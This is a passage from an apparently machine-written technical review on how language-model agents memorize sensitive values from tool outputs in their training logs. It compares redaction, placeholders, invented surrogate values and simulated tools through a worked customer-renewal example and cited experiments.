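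The 20 numbers leaked more from the mixture. Alone, they had no pattern the model could generalize, so validation loss stopped improving after one pass through the data. In the mixture, validation loss kept improving for about ten passes because of the ordinary examples, and the model had another chance to memorize the numbers on each pass. To measure the leakage, the researchers divided the probability that the trained model gave a secret number by the probability that a similar model that had never seen it did. This ratio was 66 times as high in the mixture for one model size and 15 times as high for another, although it varied widely between runs. A filter that misses the final answer in one log out of a hundred would create a similar mixture, and the developer's validation curve would look normal.

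### Evidence that visible values can still leak

The copying result has exceptions. In the basic version of the applicant task, the model extracts an email address, a phone number and a postal address that appear word for word in the file. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested memorization by removing the file, and found that it rose with the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and was greater with smaller training sets. Copying did not completely protect these values, even though they were visible throughout training.

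The models in these tests had 70 and 160 million parameters, and each had to find the right details in about 550 words of messy paperwork that also mentioned other people. If they copied unreliably, memorizing the details would still have lowered the training loss somewhat. The researchers also used more sensitive measures than exact recovery, comparing scores for details from training with scores for details the model had never seen. Schwarzschild and colleagues propose varying the starting model's ability to use its context, which would test whether unreliable copying explains the memorization. Without that test, it is unclear whether their near-zero results apply to small models or to values buried in long tool outputs.

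Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that models can leak personal data that they read during fine-tuning but never had to repeat. They fine-tuned seven models to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries, a task that doesn't require patients' names. To test for leakage, they gave each model the 50 tokens that precede a name in a training record and checked whether it produced the name.

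Fine-tuning had mixed effects. When each model wrote its most likely continuation, the number of names extracted rose for two of the seven models, from 3 to 7 and from 12 to 19. It was unchanged for two and fell for three. When the attacker also supplied the first letter of the name, extractions rose for four models and fell for three. The largest increase was in Llama 3.2 1B, from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15.

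Whether this conflicts with the canary results depends on which tokens the loss covered. Szep and colleagues describe the names as absent from the training targets. If "targets" means the follow-up plans and the loss also covered the summaries, the model was trained to predict each name from text that did not contain it. Memorization would then be expected from the canary results, and a loss mask would address it. If the loss covered only the plans, the model leaked names it was never trained to predict. That would not contradict the canary experiments, which tested values that the response repeats. But it would mean that a mask can leave some memorization of text that the model only reads.

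The size of the effect is also uncertain because the fine-tuned model is compared with the model before fine-tuning, which has not learned how German discharge summaries are written. A fine-tuned model may complete more names because it has learned where names occur and which are common in such documents. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out this weakness in general-purpose reference models and compare each model with one trained in the same way on different records.

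### Repetition, timing and other records

More appearances raise exposure when the code is redacted, but the number of appearances alone is a poor guide to memorization. In the hospital data, how often a real name occurred in the discharge summaries explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it. The frequent names in document headers leaked only when the learning rate was ten times as high.

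Timing matters as well. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave each redacted Banking77 canary eight appearances and placed them all in the first, middle or last fifth of training. The table shows median exposure at the end:

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling towards zero | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the model memorized the most recent canaries best. When the learning rate fell during training, the model barely memorized the last canaries, which appeared as updates were becoming very small. The two schedules also differed in their peak and total learning rates, so the shape of the schedule may not explain the whole difference.

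A canary's exposure also depends on the other training examples. Redacted Banking77 canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times, and 13.29, the maximum, when some of the others appeared up to 64 times. That change also increased the total number of canary examples. In the email task, the researchers kept the examples the same but moved a second group of 64 canaries from just after the first group to just before it. This raised exposure for 86 percent of the first group, with a median increase of 4.77 bits. The cause is unknown. A small trial with a few redacted logs could therefore underestimate the risk of including the same logs in a large training run.

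### Penalizing what other records can't predict

If memorization begins where the context and the shared patterns in the data stop helping, a developer can try to detect that point during training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the records into two halves and train a reference model on one of them. While the main model trains on the other half, they compare the two models' predictions for each target token:

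advantage = log p(token | main model) − log p(token | reference model).

Both models can learn to copy a visible price or apply a shared rule, so the advantage on such tokens stays small. When a price appears in only one half and is missing from the context, the main model gains a large advantage by memorizing it. The method, called TRAP, does not require anyone to label the sensitive values. For each token whose advantage exceeds a threshold ε, it adds a penalty of w × (advantage − ε), which multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by 1 − w. The gradient is therefore zero when w = 1 and reversed when w is larger.

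In the mixture with 20 favourite numbers, the researchers scored leakage from 0, where training secrets can't be distinguished from unseen ones, to 1, where they can be distinguished perfectly. For a 160-million-parameter model trained through a small adapter (a limited set of added weights), the penalty reduced the score from 0.51 to 0.14 with almost no loss in prediction quality. An untrained model scored 0.11. With only 20 secrets, scores up to about 0.27 can arise by chance, so a score of 0.14 is not detectable leakage. On medical diagnoses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method halved leakage with a small loss in quality, but these results come from single runs.

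The main model learns from only half the records, and the method has no formal guarantee. It also loses its advantage if Halden Freight's price appears in logs in both halves, because both models can then memorize it. To prevent this, a company would have to keep all the logs about one customer in the same half, which is difficult when a single tool result lists many customers.

### Auditing with the value visible, hidden and substituted

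Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low exposure when codes are visible does not guarantee privacy. Their results cover supervised fine-tuning and random codes, and may differ for facts about a person. The codes appeared in users' messages or on a screenshot, not in tool outputs halfway through a long run. Developers who rely on copying or redaction need to test it on their own logs.

The support company could invent several dozen customers, give each a random price, and create logs in the same form as the Halden Freight record. These canaries should pass through the company's usual filters before training, so that the test includes the filters' mistakes. Afterwards, the company would prompt the model with each log up to the point where it first states the price, and vary the database's reply:

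| Price in the database's reply | What the model writes | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original price | Copying or memorization; the test can't tell them apart |
| Substituted | New price | The model follows the tool |
| Substituted | Original price | The model has memorized the price and overrides the tool |
| Hidden | Original price | The model has memorized the price |

The hidden version also needs an exposure measurement, because a model can rank the right price first and still write something else. It must omit every earlier mention of the price, including any in the model's own reasoning. To exclude earlier mentions when testing essays that repeated a name or phone number, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues started the prompt after the last occurrence before the one being tested.

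The company also needs canaries that it leaves out of training, to measure the exposure that occurs by chance. The canaries it trains on need to appear at different points in the run and different numbers of times. If the filters handle some kinds of log differently, each kind needs its own canaries. An audit that planted only logs with the price intact could find no memorization and miss every log in which a filter had removed the price from the reply but left it in the answer.

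## Placeholders and templates in stored trajectories

A developer who removes the price from every line of the Halden Freight log has to decide what to put in its place. The choice affects what the log still reveals about the customer and how well a model trained on it will handle real prices.

### The forms a removal can take

Deletion removes a value without leaving a marker. A generic marker replaces every removed value with the same string, such as [REDACTED]. A typed and numbered placeholder identifies the type of value removed and gives each distinct value its own number, so [PRICE_1] means the same price throughout the trajectory. A template replaces a whole tool result, keeping the field names and layout but leaving the fields empty.

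| Form | Line 3, database reply | Line 4, reasoning | Line 7, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Contact: r.moen@halden.example. Renewal price: 48,250. | 48,250 is above 40,000 | The renewal price for Halden Freight is 48,250. |
| Deletion | Contact: . Renewal price: . | is above 40,000 | The renewal price for Halden Freight is . |
| Generic marker | Contact: [REDACTED]. Renewal price: [REDACTED]. | [REDACTED] is above 40,000 | The renewal price for Halden Freight is [REDACTED]. |
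| Typed and numbered | Contact: [EMAIL_1]. Renewal price: [PRICE_1]. | [PRICE_1] is above 40,000 | The renewal price for Halden Freight is [PRICE_1]. |
| Template | contact: (empty text); renewal_price: (empty number) | Needs one of the forms above | Needs one of the forms above |

The amount in line 5 changes in the same way as the price in line 7. If the developer replaces every occurrence, all of these forms keep the digits out of the input and the targets, so the model has no figure to memorize. The decision to escalate remains, however, and still shows that the price is above 40,000.

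Deletion reveals the least, but it is ambiguous because a removed price looks the same as a missing one. A model might learn to escalate when a tool returns a blank reply. A generic marker shows where values stood but makes different values look the same. If a database returned this year's price and last year's, both would read [REDACTED]. Numbered placeholders keep the two apart and show which of them the final answer repeats. A template exposes the structure of the database, which a supplier of licensed data may consider confidential. If it keeps an empty slot for each record, it also exposes the number of records.

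Models do better when they can tell hidden values apart. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) hid names and other identifying details in questions they gave GPT-4o mini, without training it on such text. On a test of multi-step reasoning, it scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with typed and numbered tags, 0.58 with unnumbered category labels and 0.52 with a generic marker. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program can turn numbered tags back into names before grading an answer, but can't do so with a generic marker.

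Placeholder numbering should restart in each trajectory. If Halden Freight were [COMPANY_731] in every log, a model could learn facts about [COMPANY_731] from many of them, and anyone who worked out which customer the label stood for could ask for those facts. A shared label would also reconnect the two logs that together place the price between 40,000 and 50,000.

### Hiding the customer instead of the price

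A developer can also leave the price in the log and hide whose price it is. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models in roughly this way in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, numbered separately in each document. They kept numbers and dates because they expected the text to lose too much meaning without them.

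In the Halden Freight log, the customer's name would become [COMPANY_1] and the price would stay. The model could still practise comparing 48,250 with 40,000, and if it memorized the figure, it couldn't link it to the customer. Replacing only the name doesn't protect values that are sensitive in themselves, such as passwords, or that identify their owner, such as the email address. A description can also identify someone without a name, as in Cohen and colleagues' example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country.

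Researchers trained matched pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the text with placeholders. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a 1.7-billion-parameter model given no supporting text answered 34.7 percent of the questions correctly after training on the original text and 3.9 percent after training on the text with placeholders. On a standard reading test that supplied the relevant passage, the placeholder model scored 59.8 percent and the original-text model scored 55.9 percent.

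The model may have absorbed more than the drop in recall indicates. The procedure also replaces names in the questions, and a model can't answer where PERSON1 was born without knowing who PERSON1 is. If Cohen and colleagues replaced the names in the recall test too, a model that had memorized a fact would still have failed. Asking with the real names would be a stricter test.

Their software missed 10 to 13 percent of names. They expect these to be mostly rare names, which matter little for general knowledge, but most names in a customer database are rare. The software also gives different forms of one name different numbers, so "Halden Freight" and "Halden" would become two companies.

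### Why real values may confuse a model trained on placeholders

A train-deploy mismatch is a difference between the tool results a model sees in training and those it sees in use, and it can degrade the model's behaviour. Placeholders create this mismatch at every step that depends on the hidden value.

At line 4, the context contains "Renewal price: [PRICE_1]", and the target is that [PRICE_1] is above 40,000. The placeholder has no numeric value, so the model can't determine from the context whether the next word should be "above" or "below". Suppose 70 percent of the company's logs end in an escalation. The loss is then lowest if the model gives "above" a probability of 0.7 whenever the context contains a price placeholder.

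After the company deploys the model, the database returns 31,000. Fine-tuning on the redacted logs gave the model no practice at comparing the two numbers. It could still compare them, as it probably could before fine-tuning, or it could keep escalating in seven cases out of ten.

Placeholders do less harm to other steps. The model writes the lookup in line 2 before any placeholder appears. It fills in the amount in line 5 just by copying whatever follows "Renewal price:", which works equally well with a marker or a number.

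A mild version of this mismatch occurs in *Agent-as-Tool* (Zhang, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a planning model that delegates web searches to a second model. Zhang replaced the search results with a filler token during training, but the planner read real results in testing. The average share of exactly correct answers on four question-answering benchmarks rose from 38.4 to 40.9 percent, so the replacement didn't severely harm the agent's performance. But Zhang trained on only 180 questions, which gave bad habits little time to form, and didn't train a comparison model with the results left in.

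Deußer and colleagues cite two groups that tested pseudonymization on hospital records. Vakili and colleagues trained a Swedish clinical version of the language model BERT on pseudonymized records and found almost no change in its performance on later tasks. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues found losses that varied across five clinical tasks, along with a remaining risk that someone could re-identify patients. These results are weak evidence about agents. Developers mostly use BERT to classify or label text, so it has no occasion to write a placeholder to a user. Pseudonymization can also mean inserting realistic false names instead of markers.

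### How much agents need their observations

The harm from the mismatch depends on how much an agent's next action relies on what its tools returned. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in running agents, without training them, in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*. Their program kept the five most recent tool results and replaced each older one with a placeholder giving the tool's name and the call's arguments. They call this masking, but unlike a loss mask, it removes the text from the model's context.

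| Agent and benchmark | Accuracy with all results visible | Accuracy with old results replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GAIA | 72.8 | 68.0 |

In BrowseComp-Plus, agents search a fixed collection of documents for answers, and both agents in the table used the same strong search system there. GAIA uses the live web. The agent that gained 11.7 points could find the right documents but had trouble picking out the evidence from the rest of its context. The stronger agent's score changed by 0.1 points because the replacement corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Both agents made more than 50 additional tool calls per question.

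For the developer of a support agent, the most useful finding is that about 65 percent of the attention models gave to tool results went to the latest tenth of the preceding turns. Old results may therefore be fairly safe to replace in training logs too, especially if the deployed agent also has its old results replaced. But the price in line 3 is still recent when the model writes line 4. Unlike a redacted training log, the experiments also let agents keep all their own reasoning, including any figures they had copied into it, and reopen a page after its text had disappeared.

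Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with placeholders in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on 65,000 trajectories in which it crops or enlarges parts of an image to answer questions. One version received the cropped images, while the other received the text "[Image output skipped]" in place of each one, both in training and in use. The placeholder version averaged 71.23 percent across six benchmarks, compared with 69.84 percent for the version with real crops. Cui and colleagues cite this result in support of using tools as temporary aids during training.

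This result is weak evidence that placeholders would be harmless in the Halden Freight log. The model still had the full image, and a crop adds at most finer detail, but the price exists only in the database's reply. Tool use didn't help much on the benchmarks either. In the scores Shao and colleagues report, the original model averages 73.9 when it answers directly without tools, higher than either fine-tuned version. They tested one base model with one random seed and limit their claim to current benchmarks of this kind.

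Another of their experiments suggests that placeholders may not keep tool outputs secret. They took 1,000 of the training trajectories and asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to answer the question in each. It was right 51.2 percent of the time from the question alone, 73.5 percent when it also had the image, and 73.1 percent when it had no image but could read the agent's first reasoning and cropping code. The text accompanying the tool call therefore helped about as much as the image. In a customer log, the agent's reasoning could reveal a hidden reply in the same way.

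### Ways the trained agent can fail

The agent may write the placeholder instead of a real price, because line 7 trains it to tell an employee that the renewal price is [PRICE_1]. An agent that has learned to copy should write the real price once the database returns one, just as the models trained on visible canary codes wrote whatever new code the prompt showed. The risk is greater when the lookup fails or the agent skips it, because "[PRICE_1]" is then the most familiar ending for the sentence.

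Deußer and colleagues observed a related error in a model without special training on placeholders. They asked it which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, with "Europe" replaced by a numbered location tag. The model answered with an invented tag, "COUNTRY NAME" in angle brackets, although it had correctly named the United Kingdom when asked the original question. This single example shows that the error can happen, but not how often an agent trained on redacted logs would make it.

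The agent may also invent a value. Incomplete redaction trains it to state a price without a source, as with the redacted canaries. Complete redaction causes a milder version of this problem because it trains the agent to continue confidently after an uninformative reply. The agent may then supply a number when the real database returns an empty record.

In a smaller experiment, Shao and colleagues trained one model on trajectories that kept the cropping code but not the reasoning, and again returned only placeholders. The model averaged 61.8 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 73.1 percent for a model trained with both code and reasoning. They suggest that accuracy fell because the model behaved as if it had seen regions that no tool had shown it.

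Agents might also learn to ignore tool results, because the replies they see in training are always empty. The evidence is mixed. When Shao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the version with real images stopped calling its tools by step 300, while the placeholder version still used them in about 75 percent of cases at the end. But calling a tool doesn't show that an agent uses the result. Cohen and colleagues found that training on placeholders made models rely more on outside evidence. In one test, where both models in a pair had a search tool, the placeholder model called it for 56 percent of the questions and the ordinary model for 41 percent. The placeholder model also gave fewer answers that the retrieved text didn't support.

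Their placeholders carried information, which may explain the difference. A model has to read the passage to find out whether PERSON12 or PERSON184 won the election. The Halden Freight log contains only one price, so the answer is always [PRICE_1], and the agent can write that without reading line 3.

Finally, the agent may escalate for no visible reason, as in the 70 percent example. That failure is a prediction about training, but Deußer and colleagues describe a model that lost track of a comparison when it couldn't see the numbers. Asked what had happened to a euro that traded at 1.36 dollars yesterday and 1.40 today, the model correctly answered that the euro had risen. When numbered tags replaced the two rates, it first assumed, with no support from the question, that the euro now cost more dollars, and then concluded that the euro had fallen.

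A developer could reduce this risk by recording the result of the comparison, for example as "[PRICE_1], above the limit". This note reveals nothing about Halden Freight beyond what the escalation already reveals. But the real database doesn't add such a note, so the mismatch remains unless another program adds it when the model is in use.

### Mixing in real values and varying the markers

The simplest remedy is to train also on harmless trajectories that contain actual values instead of placeholders. The support company could create fictitious customers in a test copy of its database and let an agent process their renewals. In these logs, a price of 48,250 would lead to an escalation and one of 31,000 would not. The redacted logs would contribute the odd requests and unusual sequences of steps that occur only with real customers.

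This should help most with the decisions, because the model would practise comparing real numbers. But the model could learn separate habits for logs with and without markers, and then the redacted logs would teach it little about handling real prices. Ordinary examples can also give a model more time to memorize the few secrets that a filter missed, as they did with the 20 favourite numbers.

Varying the markers discourages the model from writing [PRICE_1] by habit. If every log uses the same string, the model can predict it from the words "The renewal price is". If each log uses a random number, such as [PRICE_6127] or [PRICE_0384], the model can produce the right marker only by copying it from the database's reply. Training then rewards reading the tool result, which the agent will need to do with real prices. Changing the wording and brackets as well should make the model less dependent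 on any one format.

Both remedies follow from experiments on copying, but those experiments didn't test redacted agent logs. A company could test the remedies cheaply by training one model on each mixture and giving each model renewals just above and just below the limit. Including some failed lookups would show whether the agent writes a marker or makes up a price.

With either remedy, the redacted logs still have no numbers to compare. Invented but realistic prices would supply them, but could contradict the rest of the log.

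### Keeping the placeholders in use

The mismatch disappears if the agent also sees placeholders after deployment. A trusted program between the agent and its tools replaces each sensitive value with a placeholder before the agent reads it. The program stores the value that each placeholder represents and puts it back in any agent output that leaves the system.

| Step | What the agent reads or writes | What happens outside the agent |
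|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Renewal price: [PRICE_1] | The database returns 48,250 |
| Comparison | Is [PRICE_1] above 40,000? Yes. | The program compares 48,250 with 40,000 |
| Escalation | Escalate, amount [PRICE_1] | The ticket system receives 48,250 |
| Final answer | The renewal price is [PRICE_1] | The employee reads 48,250 |

Cohen and colleagues use this arrangement for names. They replace the names in a question and its supporting text with placeholders, run the model, and restore the names in its answer. A company that runs an agent this way stores logs that are already redacted, as long as it keeps the list linking placeholders to values somewhere else.

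The agent needs training to work with placeholders. Deußer and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on answering questions from retrieved documents, and its score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 when they replaced names and other details with numbered tags. Adding a sentence to tell the model about the anonymization made no consistent difference. The models that Cohen and colleagues trained on placeholders answered better from retrieved text than their ordinary counterparts. The two studies used different models and tests, so they are only loosely comparable, but their findings fit the idea that tool results should look alike in training and use.

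The program has to perform every operation that depends on a hidden value, which is why the table includes a separate step for the comparison. Each yes-or-no answer gives the agent one bit of information, so it could work out any whole-number price below 100,000 with 17 well-chosen questions, and the answers would end up in the log. The program should therefore compare prices only with the limits in the company's rules.

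The program should also check all outgoing text for placeholders that it can't resolve. This would catch an invented tag like "COUNTRY NAME" before a customer saw it, but not an invented price. An agent that never sees the price can't notice that someone has typed 482,500 by mistake, so the program would have to check for that too. The arrangement suits names, account numbers and amounts that the agent mostly passes from one tool to another. It works poorly for a customer's complaint or a contract clause, because the agent has to understand the text that the placeholder would hide.

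## Substituting invented values for real tool results

A surrogate is an invented but realistic value that replaces a real one. If a developer writes the same surrogate into the database's reply, the reasoning, the later tool calls and the final answer, the model can still learn to read a price, compare it with the limit and copy it. The altered reply is called a counterfactual observation because it differs from what the tool returned.

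| Line | Original | With invented values |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task | Prepare the renewal for Halden Freight. Any price above 40,000 needs a manager's approval. | Prepare the renewal for Corven Haulage. Any price above 40,000 needs a manager's approval. |
| 2. Tool call | Look up "Halden Freight". | Look up "Corven Haulage". |
| 3. Observation | Contact: r.moen@halden.example. Renewal price: 48,250. | Contact: t.abel@corven.example. Renewal price: 61,900. |
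| 4. Reasoning | 48,250 is above 40,000, so a manager has to approve this. | 61,900 is above 40,000, so a manager has to approve this. |
| 5. Tool call | Escalate "Halden Freight", amount 48,250. | Escalate "Corven Haulage", amount 61,900. |
| 6. Observation | Escalation received. | Escalation received. |
| 7. Final answer | The renewal price for Halden Freight is 48,250. | The renewal price for Corven Haulage is 61,900. |

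The developer also replaces the customer's name, because otherwise the log would contain a false price for a real company. The model can now carry out the comparison in line 4, which it could not do with [PRICE_1], and the database's reply looks like those the agent will get in use.

Missing an occurrence of the real value does more harm here than with placeholders. If line 3 gives 61,900 but line 7 still gives 48,250, the model has to produce the real price from its weights, as it does after incomplete redaction, and it also learns to contradict the database.

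### Drawing a new value each time

Training usually passes over the same logs several times, so the developer can either invent a price once and keep it or draw a new one on each pass.

Suppose the surrogate is equally likely to be any whole number from 40,001 to 99,999. If the developer keeps one surrogate, 61,900, the model can reduce its loss either by copying the price from the database's reply or by memorizing it. If the developer draws a new surrogate each time, the model has no stable price to memorize. A model that ignores the reply can at best spread its probability evenly over all 59,999 prices, for a loss of ln 59,999 ≈ 11.0 nats. To predict the price any better, it has to read the reply.

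Substitution removes the real price from the log whether the invented price is fixed or redrawn. Redrawing also keeps the model from absorbing the invented price. The canary experiments suggest that a model that copies reliably would barely memorize even a fixed surrogate, so redrawing should matter most for small models, long tool outputs and values the model has to calculate. This is an inference from how the loss works, and a developer could test it by training one model on fixed surrogates and another on redrawn ones, then asking both for the price with the tool result hidden.

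The argument holds only if the draw does not depend on the true value, meaning that the probability of drawing a surrogate s is the same whatever the real price p is. Adding noise to the real price breaks this condition. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a privacy program that deliberately does something similar. When a user asks about services near an address, it shifts the house number by between 2 and 8 so that the answer still fits the neighbourhood.

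Redrawing the surrogates makes such noise less protective. If each surrogate lies at a random point within 2,000 of Halden Freight's price, one draw narrows the price to a range 4,000 wide, but the average of 100 draws has a standard error of about 115. A model that learns the centre of the distribution has then learned the price almost exactly.

The invented value can also depend on the real one in ways that are easier to overlook. A generator that preserves the number of digits reveals the price's order of magnitude. A generator that never draws the true value reveals almost nothing when there are 59,999 possible prices, but it gives away the true value when a field can only be "yes" or "no". Keeping the invented price above 40,000 also depends on the real price, but reveals only what the escalation already does.

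### Training on altered passages

Researchers first trained models on altered text to make them rely on what they read instead of what they remember. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions with supporting passages and replaced every occurrence of the answer with another name, date or number. In one passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. A model that follows the passage should answer "Taiwan".

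The models had been trained on the original passages and were tested only on questions they had answered correctly before the substitution. A model trained on the Natural Questions dataset usually gave the substituted answer no more than half the time, and it returned to the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases. A model trained on news questions returned to the original answer in up to 75 percent of cases. The remaining answers matched neither version. Among models ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, larger ones returned to the original answer more often.

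This looks inconsistent with the canary experiments, where models trained on visible codes copied whatever new code the prompt showed. The difference may come from the training data. Longpre and colleagues trained their answer-writing model on one document per question, chosen by a search system, and a document chosen this way does not always contain the answer. When it didn't, the model had to learn the answer without a source, as it does after incomplete redaction. They list retrieval quality during training as one factor that affects how much a model relies on memory.

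Adding altered passages to the training data made the model's reliance on remembered answers negligible. It also improved F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 4 to 7 percent on questions from a different source. For the support company, the equivalent benefit would be an agent that reports the new price of 51,000 when the database returns it, even if it has absorbed the old price.

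*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) qualifies this result. It points out that random substitutes can be absurd, such as naming the song "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. When the researchers used plausible substitutes instead, models gave the original answer more often. A test with implausible substitutes can therefore overstate how closely an agent follows its tools.

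An agent that copies everything it reads will also copy the wrong customer's record. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) write in *Faithfulness-QA* that Knowledge-Aware Fine-Tuning, a method by Li and colleagues, includes irrelevant passages as well as altered ones. A developer could do the same with tool results by including logs in which the lookup returns the wrong customer and the agent searches again.

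This training may need little data. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a method that trains models to copy from the supplied text. The method outperformed earlier ones on altered passages with training data built from 365 pairs of questions and passages, while the strongest competitor used 18,000 examples. All these projects measured which answer a model gives when the supplied text contradicts what it has memorized. The results are evidence that altered data teaches models to answer from the text, but only indirect evidence that it prevents memorization.

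### Simulating every tool result

A developer can go further and never call the real tool during training. Sun and colleagues trained search agents this way, using a language model to simulate the search engine. For each query, the model writes five documents of about 30 words. The word "useful" or "noisy" in its prompt determines whether the documents help to answer the question.

The share of noisy results changes during training. At step i of m, the probability of noise is

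pᵢ = pₛ + (pₑ − pₛ)(4^(i/m) − 1)/3,

where pₛ and pₑ are the starting and final probabilities. Halfway through, it has moved only a third of the way from pₛ to pₑ, so the agent practises on mostly easier results before the hard ones arrive.

All the agents then used real Google search in the tests. These are the average percentages of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters:

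| Source of search results during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.82 |
| Google | 32.81 |
| Simulator with 14 billion parameters, prompted only | 31.50 |
| Simulator with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 30.47 |
| Simulator with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 33.53 |
| Simulator with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 34.47 |

An agent can evidently learn to use a search engine without seeing its output. The largest simulator's lead over Google seems to come mostly from control over difficulty. When the researchers fixed the probability of noise at 0.5 throughout, the score fell to 32.59, about the same as with Google.

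As built, this system would not keep Halden Freight's price out of a model. The researchers designed it to avoid the cost and unpredictability of live searches. They fine-tuned the simulator on real search results, so its weights may hold some of them. They also put the correct answer in the simulator's prompt and based the agent's reward on how well its answer matched. To protect a customer database, a developer would have to give the simulator invented records and reward the agent for reporting the invented price.

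In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026), Tang, Huang and colleagues train agents on invented tool results. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, generates the task, simulates the user, writes the tool results and grades the run. The tools are names and parameter descriptions from a public collection, and none of them has to work. The researchers argue that tool results need only be reasonable and consistent. For example, an agent learning to use a weather service has to pass the right city and date and read the right fields, and the actual temperature matters less.

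They trained three models in this environment. The table gives scores before and after training on one benchmark of extended tool use and two customer-service tests:

| Agent | Multi-turn tool calls | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.00 → 7.88 | 4.39 → 5.26 | 26 → 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.12 → 35.62 | 27.19 → 28.07 | 22 → 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.88 → 46.38 | 42.98 → 45.61 | 24 → 26 |

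Qwen3-8B improved in an environment that it had simulated itself, so the gain did not require a stronger model's knowledge. But the method lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 0.8 points on one set of single-turn calls. The same model scored 38.75 on multi-turn calls when trained with a competing method that builds its environments from program code and databases.

Simulated tools are also less convincing than simulated users. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated 100 simulated runs from 1 to 5, giving the tools 3.77 and the users 4.64. Allowing longer runs lowered the trained Qwen3-8B's multi-turn score from 46.38 to 44.25, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the limits of both agent and simulator over many steps. For a support company, the larger drawback is that a fully simulated environment doesn't use the company's own logs.

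### Surrogates compared with placeholders

The most quotable figure in favour of surrogates comes from prompts rather than training. Jathanna's SurrogateShield runs on a user's computer, replaces personal details before a prompt goes to a remote model, and restores them in the answer. Prompts altered with surrogates kept 94.85 percent of their "semantic utility", compared with 81.59 percent for placeholders, as measured by BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's internal representations. The surrogates' advantage is unsurprising, because a surrogate such as "Ashley Wise" resembles the original "Sarah Mitchell" more than "[PERSON]" does. Jathanna did not measure whether the remote model's answers were better.

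A language model recovered 0 of 196 original details replaced with surrogates and 3 of 196 replaced with placeholders, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared surrogates and placeholders on medical reports, again without training models on the altered text. When recognizing names, the software's output agreed with its output on the original text at a level of 0.611 for surrogates and 0.004 for placeholders, mostly because the software never labels "[PERSON]" as a name. Placeholders did better on sorting text into the sections of a report, a task that depends on whole passages. The original score of 0.749 fell by 0.038 with placeholders and by 0.072 with surrogates.

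In an agent log, copying a price into a tool call depends on individual tokens, while recognizing that a customer wants to cancel depends on the whole message. A developer could reasonably replace prices and identifiers with invented values, but use placeholders in a long complaint where the exact names don't matter.

The choice between placeholders and surrogates can also affect what a model recalls from elsewhere. Maier and colleagues asked a large model to pick a hidden person's name from ten candidates. In public court judgments, it chose correctly 34 percent of the time with placeholders and 11 percent with surrogates, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They suggest that the model had memorized the judgments, and that a surrogate suppresses recall by supplying a conflicting name. In hospital letters with restricted access, accuracy was near chance with both. Private customer logs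 are more like the hospital letters, so the choice probably makes little difference to their secrecy.

The closest evidence from training comes from Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*. They remove memorized names by disabling parts of a trained model. To get a comparison model that has never seen the names, they fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B on the same records with invented values. They try three generators for these values. One makes pseudo-words, so "Parker Friesen" becomes "Luleh Adefagam". Another uses Faker, a library that generates realistic values, and produces "Brittney Reeves". The third, a hybrid, uses pseudo-words for names and Faker for most other fields.

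To test for leakage, they hid one real name in each of 301 training records and had the model rank 50 candidates:

| Training text | True name ranked first | Records out of 301 |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 11.96% | 36 |
| Pseudo-words | 1.33% | 4 |
| Faker | 2.99% | 9 |
| Hybrid | 4.32% | 13 |
| Random guessing | 2% | 6 |

All three generators removed most of the leakage. Shaaban and Elmahallawy conclude that realistic surrogates let the model learn more of the real data, but the table supports this only weakly, since the three results differ by only a few records. The hybrid generator also used pseudo-words for names and had the highest figure on a test about names, so realistic names can't be the whole cause.

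They also compared training on pseudo-words with training on text in which software had masked the names, this time using Gemma 2 2B. By sampling text from the models, an attacker extracted 474 real names from the one trained on the original records, 56 from the one trained on masked text and none from the one trained on pseudo-words. The pseudo-word model was also better at predicting the ordinary words in new records. But the masking software misses some names, whereas the pseudo-words replaced names already labelled in the dataset. The two models also had different training objectives. The comparison therefore shows the value of finding every name at least as much as the value of using pseudo-words.

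### Contradictions, coincidences and false facts

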